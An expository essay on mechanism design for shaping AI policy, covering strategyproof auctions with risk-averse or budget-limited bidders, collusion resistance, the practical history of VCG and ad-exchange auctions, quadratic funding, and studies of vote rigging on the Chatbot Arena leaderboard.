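Bidders in a second-price auction for a single item still have a dominant strategy when they are both risk-averse and short of cash. Che and Gale show that each bidder should bid the highest price at which winning is no worse than losing. If an item is worth 30 to a bidder who has 12 in cash and can borrow at 50% interest, that price is 24, because 12 + 1.5 × 12 = 30. The same reasoning applies to the pivotal mechanism with two options. However, a report of 24 reflects the cost of credit as well as the stakeholder's value.

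Feng, Hartline and Li (2020), in *Selling to Non-linear Agents*, go further with an auction for bidders who each want one of several identical items. Each bidder reports a demand curve, which shows the chance of winning that the bidder would buy at each price per unit of chance. At a price of 0.6, for instance, a 50% chance costs 0.30, whether or not the bidder wins. The other bidders' reports determine the price, and the bidder gets the chance that its own curve specifies at that price. A false curve can't get the bidder a chance it prefers, so honesty is a dominant strategy for bidders who are risk-averse, have budgets, or both. To make the chances fit the number of items, the auctioneer ranks bidders by a lottery that favours those who demand more.

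Risk aversion alone doesn't change these demand curves. At a price of 0.6, a bidder with a value of 0.8 could buy a 50% chance, a gamble with an average gain of 0.1. Buying the whole item gives it a certain gain of 0.2, so it does that instead. But with a budget of 0.40, it can buy at most a two-thirds chance.

The sampled-reply example shows the value of this flexibility. Suppose the developer draws a price between 0 and 1, and the stakeholder with a budget of 0.40 cares only about its average gain.

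| Rule | What the stakeholder reports | Chance of preferred reply | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insured charges | 0.55 | 55% | 0.29 |
| Random price for the whole reply | 0.40 | 40% | 0.24 |
| Random price per unit of chance | Its true demand curve | 68% | 0.30 |
| Any of these, without a budget limit | The truth | 80% | 0.32 |

If losses also count double for this stakeholder, it stops buying at a price of 0.6 instead of 0.8, because it can't afford certainty and dislikes the gamble it can afford. Its chance of getting the reply it prefers under the third rule falls to 56%. Reporting its demand curve honestly is still its best strategy, but the developer can't tell from the curve whether the stakeholder cares little, has little money or dislikes risk.

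This is the most complete joint repair for the two problems, and it might suit advertisers competing for mentions in a model's replies. The auction doesn't extend directly to a policy that applies to everyone. It can sell one bidder a 68% chance of an item and another bidder a 60% chance of a different item, but it can't give the patients' association a 68% chance of direct answers and the poison centre a 60% chance of referral. The proof also assumes that bidders maximise expected utility, so it doesn't cover people who misreport to avoid disappointment.

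The similar auction in *Auction Design without Quasilinear Preferences* (Baisa, 2015) does not guarantee honest bidding. Bidders again report demand curves for chances of winning, but each pays a price per unit that rises as it buys more. The cheaper early units leave a bidder richer than a flat price would, and richer bidders want more, so they gain by overstating their demand. Feng and colleagues' rule removes this incentive by charging each bidder a single price for every unit of chance.

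Baisa's paper also shows that the right way to protect someone from risk depends on what the risk is about. In its main example, a bidder has wealth of 100, gets 4 units of satisfaction from the item, and values money at the square root of the amount. For a given average payment, this bidder prefers to pay the same amount whether it wins or loses, because it dislikes uncertainty about money. Dughmi and Peres's insurance instead varies payments to offset differences in the value of the outcome. A developer who doesn't know which kind of risk aversion its stakeholders have could easily choose the wrong repair.

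### Insurance cancels side bets

Crémer and McLean's side bets can involve large losses, and Baisa notes that such gambles don't work when bidders are risk averse. Insuring honest participants against those losses defeats the purpose of the bets.

In the earlier example with two clinics, a clinic that reports a value of 4 pays 4 for a custom feature and takes a bet on the other clinic's report. The bet is fair for an honest clinic, but a clinic with a value of 10 would lose 6 on average. Full insurance would replace the bet with a certain payment of 0. A clinic with a value of 10 could then report 4, pay 4 and gain 6.

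No other form of insurance can avoid this problem while both clinics always get the feature. If an honest clinic's payoff doesn't depend on the other clinic's report, its payment can't either, so a dishonest clinic that sends the same report pays the same amount. Dughmi and Peres's result for Bayesian mechanisms is consistent with this, because it applies when a liar and an honest participant have the same expectations about everyone else, whereas side bets require those expectations to differ.

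### Simple auctions and bidding rings

Simplicity seems to help a mechanism resist manipulation by groups. Li proved that if a mechanism is obviously strategyproof, no group can depart from honest play in a way that leaves every member strictly better off, whatever outsiders do and however any random draws turn out. When the first member departs, the best result they can get is no better than the worst result they could get by staying honest, so they can't strictly gain.

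Arribillaga, Massó and Neme (2025), in *Group Obvious Strategy-proofness*, strengthen the result for decisions with finitely many options. They define a version of obviousness for groups that coordinate their play and prove that exactly the same decision rules satisfy both this version and the original.

Neither result stops members from doing each other favours or paying for them. Li's model assumes that participants interact only through the mechanism, so one can't pay another afterwards. Suppose Alice values an item at 0.9 and Bob at 0.8, and Bob leaves a clock auction immediately. Alice saves 0.8 and Bob loses nothing, which is consistent with the theorem because only Alice gains. But if she later pays Bob 0.3, they both gain.

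Open bidding also makes such a deal easy to enforce. *Collusion and the Choice of Auction* (Robinson, 1985) shows that cartels are stable in open ascending auctions but not in sealed auctions where the winner pays its own bid. If Bob breaks his promise and keeps bidding, Alice can keep bidding too, up to 0.9, so he gains nothing.

In theory, switching from a sealed second-price auction to a simpler clock auction doesn't make rigging much easier, because a ring can already protect itself in the sealed version by having Alice bid 0.9 in advance. Choosing either format over a first-price auction gives up more protection against rings, but a first-price auction has no dominant strategy.

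With larger rings, it could matter whether the clock auction shows when each bidder leaves. If ten bidders can see each other leave, they can tell which member broke the agreement. The auctioneer could hide the exits, and the auction would still be obviously strategyproof. But Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that almost 40% of the clock's advantage in reducing bidding errors came from seeing rivals drop out, so hiding exits would probably lead to more mistakes.

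Klemperer (2002) regards ascending auctions as very vulnerable to collusion and considers adding a final sealed-bid stage. If the winner pays its own bid in that stage, honest bidding is no longer a dominant strategy. These observations concern particular auction formats and don't prove that simple mechanisms must help bidding rings.

### When stakeholders can pay each other

A much stronger result holds if stakeholders can make side payments. In *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, Goldberg and Hartline (2004) study participants who each either get what they want or don't, and who pay nothing if they don't. They show that honesty maximises the combined payoff of every possible pair only if each participant faces a fixed price that doesn't depend on anyone's report. Any mechanism that resists collusion by pairs in this way also resists collusion by larger groups.

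Under the pivotal mechanism, with honest reports of 30, 20 and −40, the patients' association pays 20 and the clinic pays 10. If the clinic reports 21 instead of 20, its own charge stays at 10 but the association's falls to 19. The association would pay the clinic up to 1 for this favour. More generally, a very small lie barely reduces the liar's own payoff, because honesty was already its best report. If the lie lowers an ally's price or raises its chance of success, the two can share the gain.

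For ordinary goods, fixed prices avoid most of the conflicts in this section. The best strategy is obvious, a risk-averse buyer faces no gamble, and a buyer without enough money can decline. Fixed prices can also bring in good revenue if the seller knows roughly what demand to expect. Feng and colleagues prove that offering prices per unit of chance to one buyer after another earns at least 60% as much as their best auction when there is one item, and at least 91% when there are 20. But if the seller knows nothing about demand except that values lie between 1 and 1,000, Goldberg and Hartline's results imply that fixed prices can't guarantee more than about a seventh of the revenue from the best single price.

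The problem is worse for a shared AI policy. If the clinic's report could change the decision, it would also change what the association gets, which the theorem rules out. The same is true of every other stakeholder's report. A developer that insists on complete resistance to paid deals must therefore ignore all the reports and fix the policy, or the probability of each policy, in advance.

Some researchers have since examined whether weaker standards of collusion resistance allow anything other than fixed prices. In Hagen's *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement* (2023), the buyer must again offer a fixed price per unit if suppliers can exchange both money and units. If they can't, more complex rules are possible, but they are inefficient and might leave the buyer with nothing. In *Incentive-compatible Collusion-resistance via Posted Prices* (2024), Ferreira, Gafni and Resnick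 count a collusive deal as a threat only if the colluders have reason to be honest with each other. For blockchain transaction fees, they find that fixed prices are still the only solution with a single bidder.

Goldberg and Hartline get further by accepting a small chance of failure. They base the price on a summary of all the reports that a small group can hardly change, then round that summary at random. Suppose 1,000 people want a service and a group of ten colludes. Whether or not its members want the service, their misreports can't move the count outside the range from 990 to 1,010. If the seller rounds the count down on a scale where each step is double the last and the starting point is random, a step has only a 3% chance of falling within that range. Otherwise, the group can't change the price. This works for a service with many separate buyers, but ten allies whose reports decide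 a close vote on a policy could still sell their influence over the result.

### Explaining a rule with more parts

Repairs also tend to make rules harder to understand. With insurance, an honest stakeholder with a value of 0.8 gains 0.32 for certain. If it reports 0.5 instead, it gains 0.425 after its preferred reply, because it pays only 0.375, and 0.125 after the other reply. It has to average these two gains to see that honesty is better, so the insured rule is not obviously strategyproof, even though honest stakeholders face no risk. Random charging isn't obviously strategyproof either, because an honest stakeholder could lose 0.40 and Li's definition treats bad luck in the same way as hostile opponents.

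The developer can easily explain to stakeholders that, under the insured rule, an honest report leaves them equally well off whichever reply the model gives, and they can check this from the two payments. That explains why honesty is safe, but not why it is better than lying. In the experiments on deferred acceptance, leaving out the calculation helped people understand what to do, but a stakeholder facing a charge of 0.48 will probably want to see the calculation.

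Side bets raise a different problem. In the version where both clinics pay 4 and take the same bet whatever they report, a clinic can easily see that lying gains nothing. Deciding whether to join is harder, because the clinic has to trust the developer's estimate of how often the two clinics' values match. A clearer explanation of the rule wouldn't help it judge that estimate.

No theorem here requires a rule that protects stakeholders from risk to be complicated. In the sampled-reply example, the developer could draw a price, announce it and ask the stakeholder whether it wants its preferred reply at that price. Almost anyone could understand this, and the stakeholder would never have to pay for a reply it didn't get. But a stakeholder with a budget of 0.40 would have to refuse half of the prices it would otherwise accept.

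## What happened when such mechanisms were used

Few organisations have run a VCG mechanism, so its history consists mostly of decisions not to use it. William Vickrey published the second-price auction in 1961, but Rothkopf still knew of nobody who had run the general version in real commerce when he wrote *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (2007).

Some of Rothkopf's reasons apply when the mechanism's assumptions fail, such as the assumptions that bidders have unlimited budgets and act separately. He advised a bidder who valued a spectrum licence at $85 million but could finance only $65 million. The bidder stopped at $65 million, and the seller could not have known that the licence was worth more to him. Other reasons would apply even if every bidder were rich, risk neutral and honest.

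### Disclosure and low revenue

Participants in a VCG mechanism are asked to reveal exactly what an outcome is worth to them, and other people can use that information. Suppose a government buys a construction project through a second-price auction and opens the bids in public. The winner bids its true cost of $100 million, the next-lowest bid is $150 million, and the government pays $150 million. Banks, unions and licensing boards now know that the winner has $50 million to spare, and they can bargain for some of it. Rothkopf and two colleagues showed in 1990 that bidders who expect this will raise their bids to cover it, so honesty stops being their best strategy and the buyer pays more.

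An AI developer would create the same problem if its stakeholders were also its customers. If a hospital reported that it placed a high value on direct answers from a medical assistant, the developer would learn how much the hospital might pay for the assistant.

An auction that reveals what bidders were willing to pay can also embarrass the seller. When New Zealand sold radio spectrum through second-price auctions, one firm bid NZ$100,000 and paid NZ$6, and another bid NZ$7 million and paid NZ$5,000. The auctions had too little competition, and the rules made that obvious to voters. The prices don't suggest that anyone bid dishonestly.

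When several items are for sale, revenue can fall to zero even with strong competition. In the auction of two spectrum licences that Ausubel and Milgrom describe, two bidders each want a single licence and a rival wants the pair. The two bidders win and pay nothing, even if each truthfully bids $2 billion, as much as the rival would pay for both licences. If only one of them had bid against the rival, it would have paid $2 billion, so adding the other reduces the seller's revenue from $2 billion to zero.

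Ausubel and Milgrom think this problem is enough to rule out VCG for most practical uses. They don't think complexity fully explains why VCG is rare, because other auctions for packages of items have worked for school milk in Chile and bus routes in London.

Low revenue should matter much less to a developer that consults people about a policy without seeking to profit from their answers. But the developer could still miss objections. Rothkopf points out that a bidder who is sure to lose has no reason to bid, although losing bids set the price. In the example of the medical assistant, the poison centre loses whether it reports −40 or does not take part. If it does not take part, the patients' association and the clinic pay nothing instead of 30, and the developer never learns that anyone objected.

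### Google's two decisions about VCG

Companies have adopted VCG pricing mainly in online advertising. In *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*, Varian and Harris (2014) describe how Google, their employer, rejected VCG pricing and reversed that decision ten years later.

Google introduced an auction for search advertisements in February 2002 in which each advertiser paid, for every click, the bid of the advertiser one place below. Despite its name, this generalised second-price auction isn't strategyproof. Suppose the top position gets 100 clicks and the next gets 80, and three advertisers value a click at 10, 8 and 5. If everyone bids honestly, the first advertiser pays 8 for each of 100 clicks and gains 200. If it instead bid just under 8, it would drop to the second position, pay 5 for each of 80 clicks and gain 400.

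VCG charges the first advertiser for the harm it does to the others. Because of its presence, the second advertiser loses 20 clicks worth 8 each and the third loses 80 clicks worth 5 each, so the first pays 560. It nets 440 in the top position, more than the 400 it could get by moving down.

A few months after the launch, the Google engineer Eric Veach worked out a truthful auction of this kind without knowing it already existed. Google considered switching that summer but dropped the idea because its engineers were busy with the existing auction, VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids. In the example, the second advertiser might have learned to bid 5.60 instead of 8. If Google had applied VCG charges to that bid, the first advertiser would have paid 512 instead of 560, and Google would have lost revenue until advertisers raised their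 bids.

In 2012 Google adopted a version of VCG for advertisements matched to the text of web pages. By then it wanted to vary the advertisements' size and layout, and VCG could set prices for any arrangement. Honest bids also stayed valid when the layout changed, and Google could enter them directly in other auctions. Varian and Harris write that the system needed many special cases and wasn't a pure Vickrey auction, but seemed to be working well, though they give no measurements. They also report that Facebook used VCG for its advertisements.

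They say most of the usual objections don't apply to auctions for clicks. For example, a bid for a click rarely reveals a major secret, but a stakeholder's report on an important AI policy might.

Governments have also sold spectrum through the combinatorial clock auction, which is related to VCG and adds rising prices to Vickrey's approach. It was becoming more popular when Levin and Skrzypacz (2014) studied it in *Are Dynamic Vickrey Auctions Practical?*. They found that it has many equilibria, including some where bidders ask for more or less than they want, or try to hurt their rivals.

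### Why advertising exchanges gave up second-price auctions

When someone opens a web page, an auction often decides which advertisement they see. An exchange runs the auction in milliseconds, and software bids on behalf of advertisers. Exchanges traditionally used second-price auctions, so this market was a very large test of a strategyproof rule.

The exchanges then abandoned the second-price auction. According to AdExchanger's *Google Switches To First-Price Auction*, others began testing or introducing first-price auctions in 2017, and Google was the last major exchange to change. Cox (2019) announced Google's decision in *Simplifying programmatic* in March 2019, saying it would reduce complexity and create a fair and transparent market. Google moved nearly all of its exchange's traffic to first-price auctions that October and finished by mid-December (Google, 2019).

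Distrust had been building for years. *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions* (Goke, Weintraub and colleagues, 2021) describes how website owners saw large gaps between the top two bids, sometimes as much as 70%. Exchanges and other sellers' agents introduced adjustable minimum prices to capture some of the difference, and advertisers suspected them of setting the minimums after seeing the bids. If so, an advertiser that bid 10 against a rival's 4 might pay 9.90, and bidding honestly would be a mistake. According to MediaPost, the exchange OpenX spent its own money on test bids at other exchanges in 2017 and found that many were in effect running "shadow" first-price auctions.

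*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) explains why second-price auctions give the auctioneer a reason to break the rules. It considers an auctioneer who communicates privately with each bidder and can deviate in any way that no single bidder can detect, and it calls an auction credible if this auctioneer still does best by following the rules.

A second-price auction isn't credible. If Alice bids $100 and the auctioneer charges her $99, she can't tell whether a rival bid $99 or the auctioneer made it up. A Connecticut auctioneer admitted to charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was much lower. In a first-price auction, Alice pays her own bid, so the auctioneer can't secretly raise the price. An ascending auction is also credible if it starts at the right minimum price. The auctioneer could still invent bids, but Alice might drop out,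 and the risk of losing the sale outweighs the possible gain.

Akbarpour and Li prove that an auction can have at most two of three properties. It can take sealed bids in a single round, be strategyproof or be credible. The theorem covers revenue-maximising auctions in which only winners pay and bidders have independent private values from the same distribution. An ascending auction is too slow for a web page, so an exchange that wants advertisers to trust its rules has to give up strategyproofness.

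The pivotal mechanism has the same weakness. The patients' association reports 30 and owes 20 because the other two reports add up to −20. A developer that kept the reports secret could claim they add up to −29 and charge the association 29. It could also charge the clinic 19 instead of 10, and neither could detect the fraud.

Publishing every report would expose the fraud, but it would bring back the problem of disclosure. Cryptography might let a developer prove that a charge is correct without revealing the reports behind it, though in 2007 Rothkopf knew of no auction that had used it. An independent auditor could check the arithmetic, but couldn't easily stop the developer from getting an ally to submit a false report.

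Distrust probably wasn't the only reason the exchanges switched. *First-price Auctions in Online Display Advertising* (Despotakis, Ravi and Sayedi, 2019) attributes the switch mainly to header bidding, in which websites ask all the exchanges for bids at the same time instead of one after another, as they had before. By some estimates, the share of top websites using header bidding rose from zero in 2014 to over 70% in 2016.

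Suppose one exchange has bids of 10 and 4, and another has bids of 7 and 6. If both run second-price auctions and pass the prices to the website, the first offers 4 and the second offers 6, so the first loses the sale even though it has the highest bidder. It can offer more if it switches to a first-price auction. In a model with two exchanges and four advertisers, Despotakis and colleagues show that both exchanges switch, although some may earn less than before.

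They point out that advertisers had always had reasons for distrust, yet exchanges changed format only after header bidding spread. Google also kept second-price auctions for its own sites, such as YouTube, where header bidding wasn't involved. Distrust alone doesn't easily explain this, because advertisers have just as much reason to worry when the auctioneer owns the advertising space. Header bidding therefore seems to explain the timing better. Credibility explains why the second-price auctions advertisers actually faced may not have been strategyproof for some time before the change. In neither account did the format fail because advertisers couldn't find their best strategy.

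First-price auctions still leave auctioneers some ways to cheat. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) proves that even the most profitable first-price auction is no longer credible if the seller has private information about its own costs. First-price auctions also don't prevent abuse elsewhere in the market. In 2025, a US court ruled against Google over several restrictions on its advertising customers. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2025), one of these restrictions had let Google's exchange adjust bids after seeing the best offer from a rival exchange.

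### What the switch cost bidders

Once honesty was no longer the best strategy, bidders had to work out how far below their values to bid. Goke and colleagues compared websites that switched between 2017 and 2020 with similar ones that hadn't. The average price of an advertisement immediately rose by 35% to 75%. After the three later switches, the increase faded within 30 to 60 days, faster each time. They conclude that bidders bid too much at first and then learned to bid less. In the long run, the two formats produced similar prices, as revenue equivalence predicts, although the market didn't meet the theorem's usual conditions.

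Average prices can return to their earlier level before every bidder has learned to adjust. *Slim Shading in Ad Auctions* (Alcobendas and Zeithammer, 2023) studied a platform that switched in early 2019. Prices on one large website returned to normal after about five weeks, but bids for individual advertisements that had been running since before the switch fell by only about 5% on average. For about three quarters of these advertisements, bids were still too high three months later. On average, the bidders acted as if the switch had made an advertisement at least 30% more valuable to them.

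The sample covers only long-running advertisements, and prices fell, so other bidders must have adjusted more. Still, the firms in it were professionals using software in a market with constant feedback. Their slow adjustment suggests that a strategyproof rule saves participants a lot of trouble when they can trust the organisation running it.

### Trials of quadratic voting and funding

Quadratic rules have been used more in practice than VCG for collective decisions. In 2019 Democrats in Colorado's House of Representatives used quadratic voting to decide which of more than 100 bills most deserved funding. *Wired* reported that 41 legislators received 100 tokens each and that a bill on equal pay came first with 60 votes. Legislators could have traded support, since they knew one another and each had favourite bills. The totals can't show whether they did, because nobody has an independent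 record of what they wanted.

Quadratic funding has moved much more money. Gitcoin, a platform that supports open-source software, began using it in 2019 and had distributed more than $50 million by 2023. An early round in 2020 had a $200,000 matching fund, with $125,000 for technology and $75,000 for media projects.

Fake accounts became a persistent problem, as Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl had expected. Gitcoin responded by asking donors for evidence of their identity from several sources, and later by giving less weight to donations from people with similar giving patterns. Some donors also had a motive that the matching formula couldn't remove. In 2022 the blockchain project Optimism gave free tokens to people who had donated through Gitcoin, so anyone hoping for more free tokens had a reason to make small donations from many accounts, whatever they thought of the projects they were funding.

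Gitcoin therefore provides direct evidence of manipulation in a working mechanism, which the many organisations that never tried VCG cannot provide. Gitcoin also shows that an operator can keep a manipulable mechanism running for years if it checks identities and revises the rules.

### Ratings and leaderboards

Some systems collect opinions from many people without payments or a guarantee of honesty. On the social network X, volunteers rate Community Notes, which add context to other people's posts. *Aggregation* describes the statistical model that decides which notes to show. The model explains each rating by the rater's general leniency, the note's quality, and how well the note's political slant matches the rater's views. X shows a note if its estimated quality is high enough, so the note needs support from people who usually disagree with each other.

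This makes it harder for a large group to win by numbers alone, but honest rating isn't necessarily anyone's best strategy. A rater's influence on a note depends partly on how they rated other notes, so a determined partisan has a reason to consider more than each note's quality.

Commercial stakes are higher on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Most voters gain nothing from the ranking, but a company whose model rises in it may attract customers and investors.

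Two studies from 2025 estimated how many dishonest votes it would take to change the rankings on Chatbot Arena. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues could identify which model had written a reply more than 95% of the time, so hiding the models' names gave little protection. In an offline simulation, roughly a thousand votes were enough to substantially change a chosen model's rank. They worked with the leaderboard's developers on defences that make such an attack harder. In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues ran simulations with about 1.7 million past votes and found that a few hundred new ones could improve a model's rank. Neither study shows that anyone had rigged the leaderboard.

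Companies can also improve their position without any false votes, so even a rule that made every voter honest wouldn't prevent it. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that some companies could test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions had scores with a typical random error of 10 points, the best score would be about 20 points too high on average.

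### Public consultations by AI developers

When AI developers have asked the public how their models should behave, they have mostly used surveys and discussions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran Collective Constitutional AI with about 1,000 Americans. Participants used Polis, an online discussion tool, to propose principles for a language model and vote on one another's proposals. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic selected statements with support across opinion groups, edited them into a constitution, and trained an experimental model to follow it.

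OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each in 2023 to experiment with democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people from around the world to rank possible replies to questions on which people's values differ. It compared their rankings with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed parts of the document that conflicted with the rankings.

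Neither consultation charged participants for influence or used a strategyproof rule, and neither company promised to follow a fixed formula. Both companies decided for themselves what to do with the answers, so there was no formal guarantee for participants to break. The consultations therefore provide no evidence that VCG or any other incentive-compatible mechanism fails when people use it to shape an AI system.

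Participants also had little to gain by misreporting. Each was one of about a thousand people, took part once, and couldn't know whether the company would act on the result. An organised group might have had more reason to try. Anthropic later added a principle about respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models and said it came from the 2023 exercise. A campaign group that had foreseen this could have benefited from sending its members to vote, but Anthropic had recruited a roughly representative sample instead of letting anyone join.
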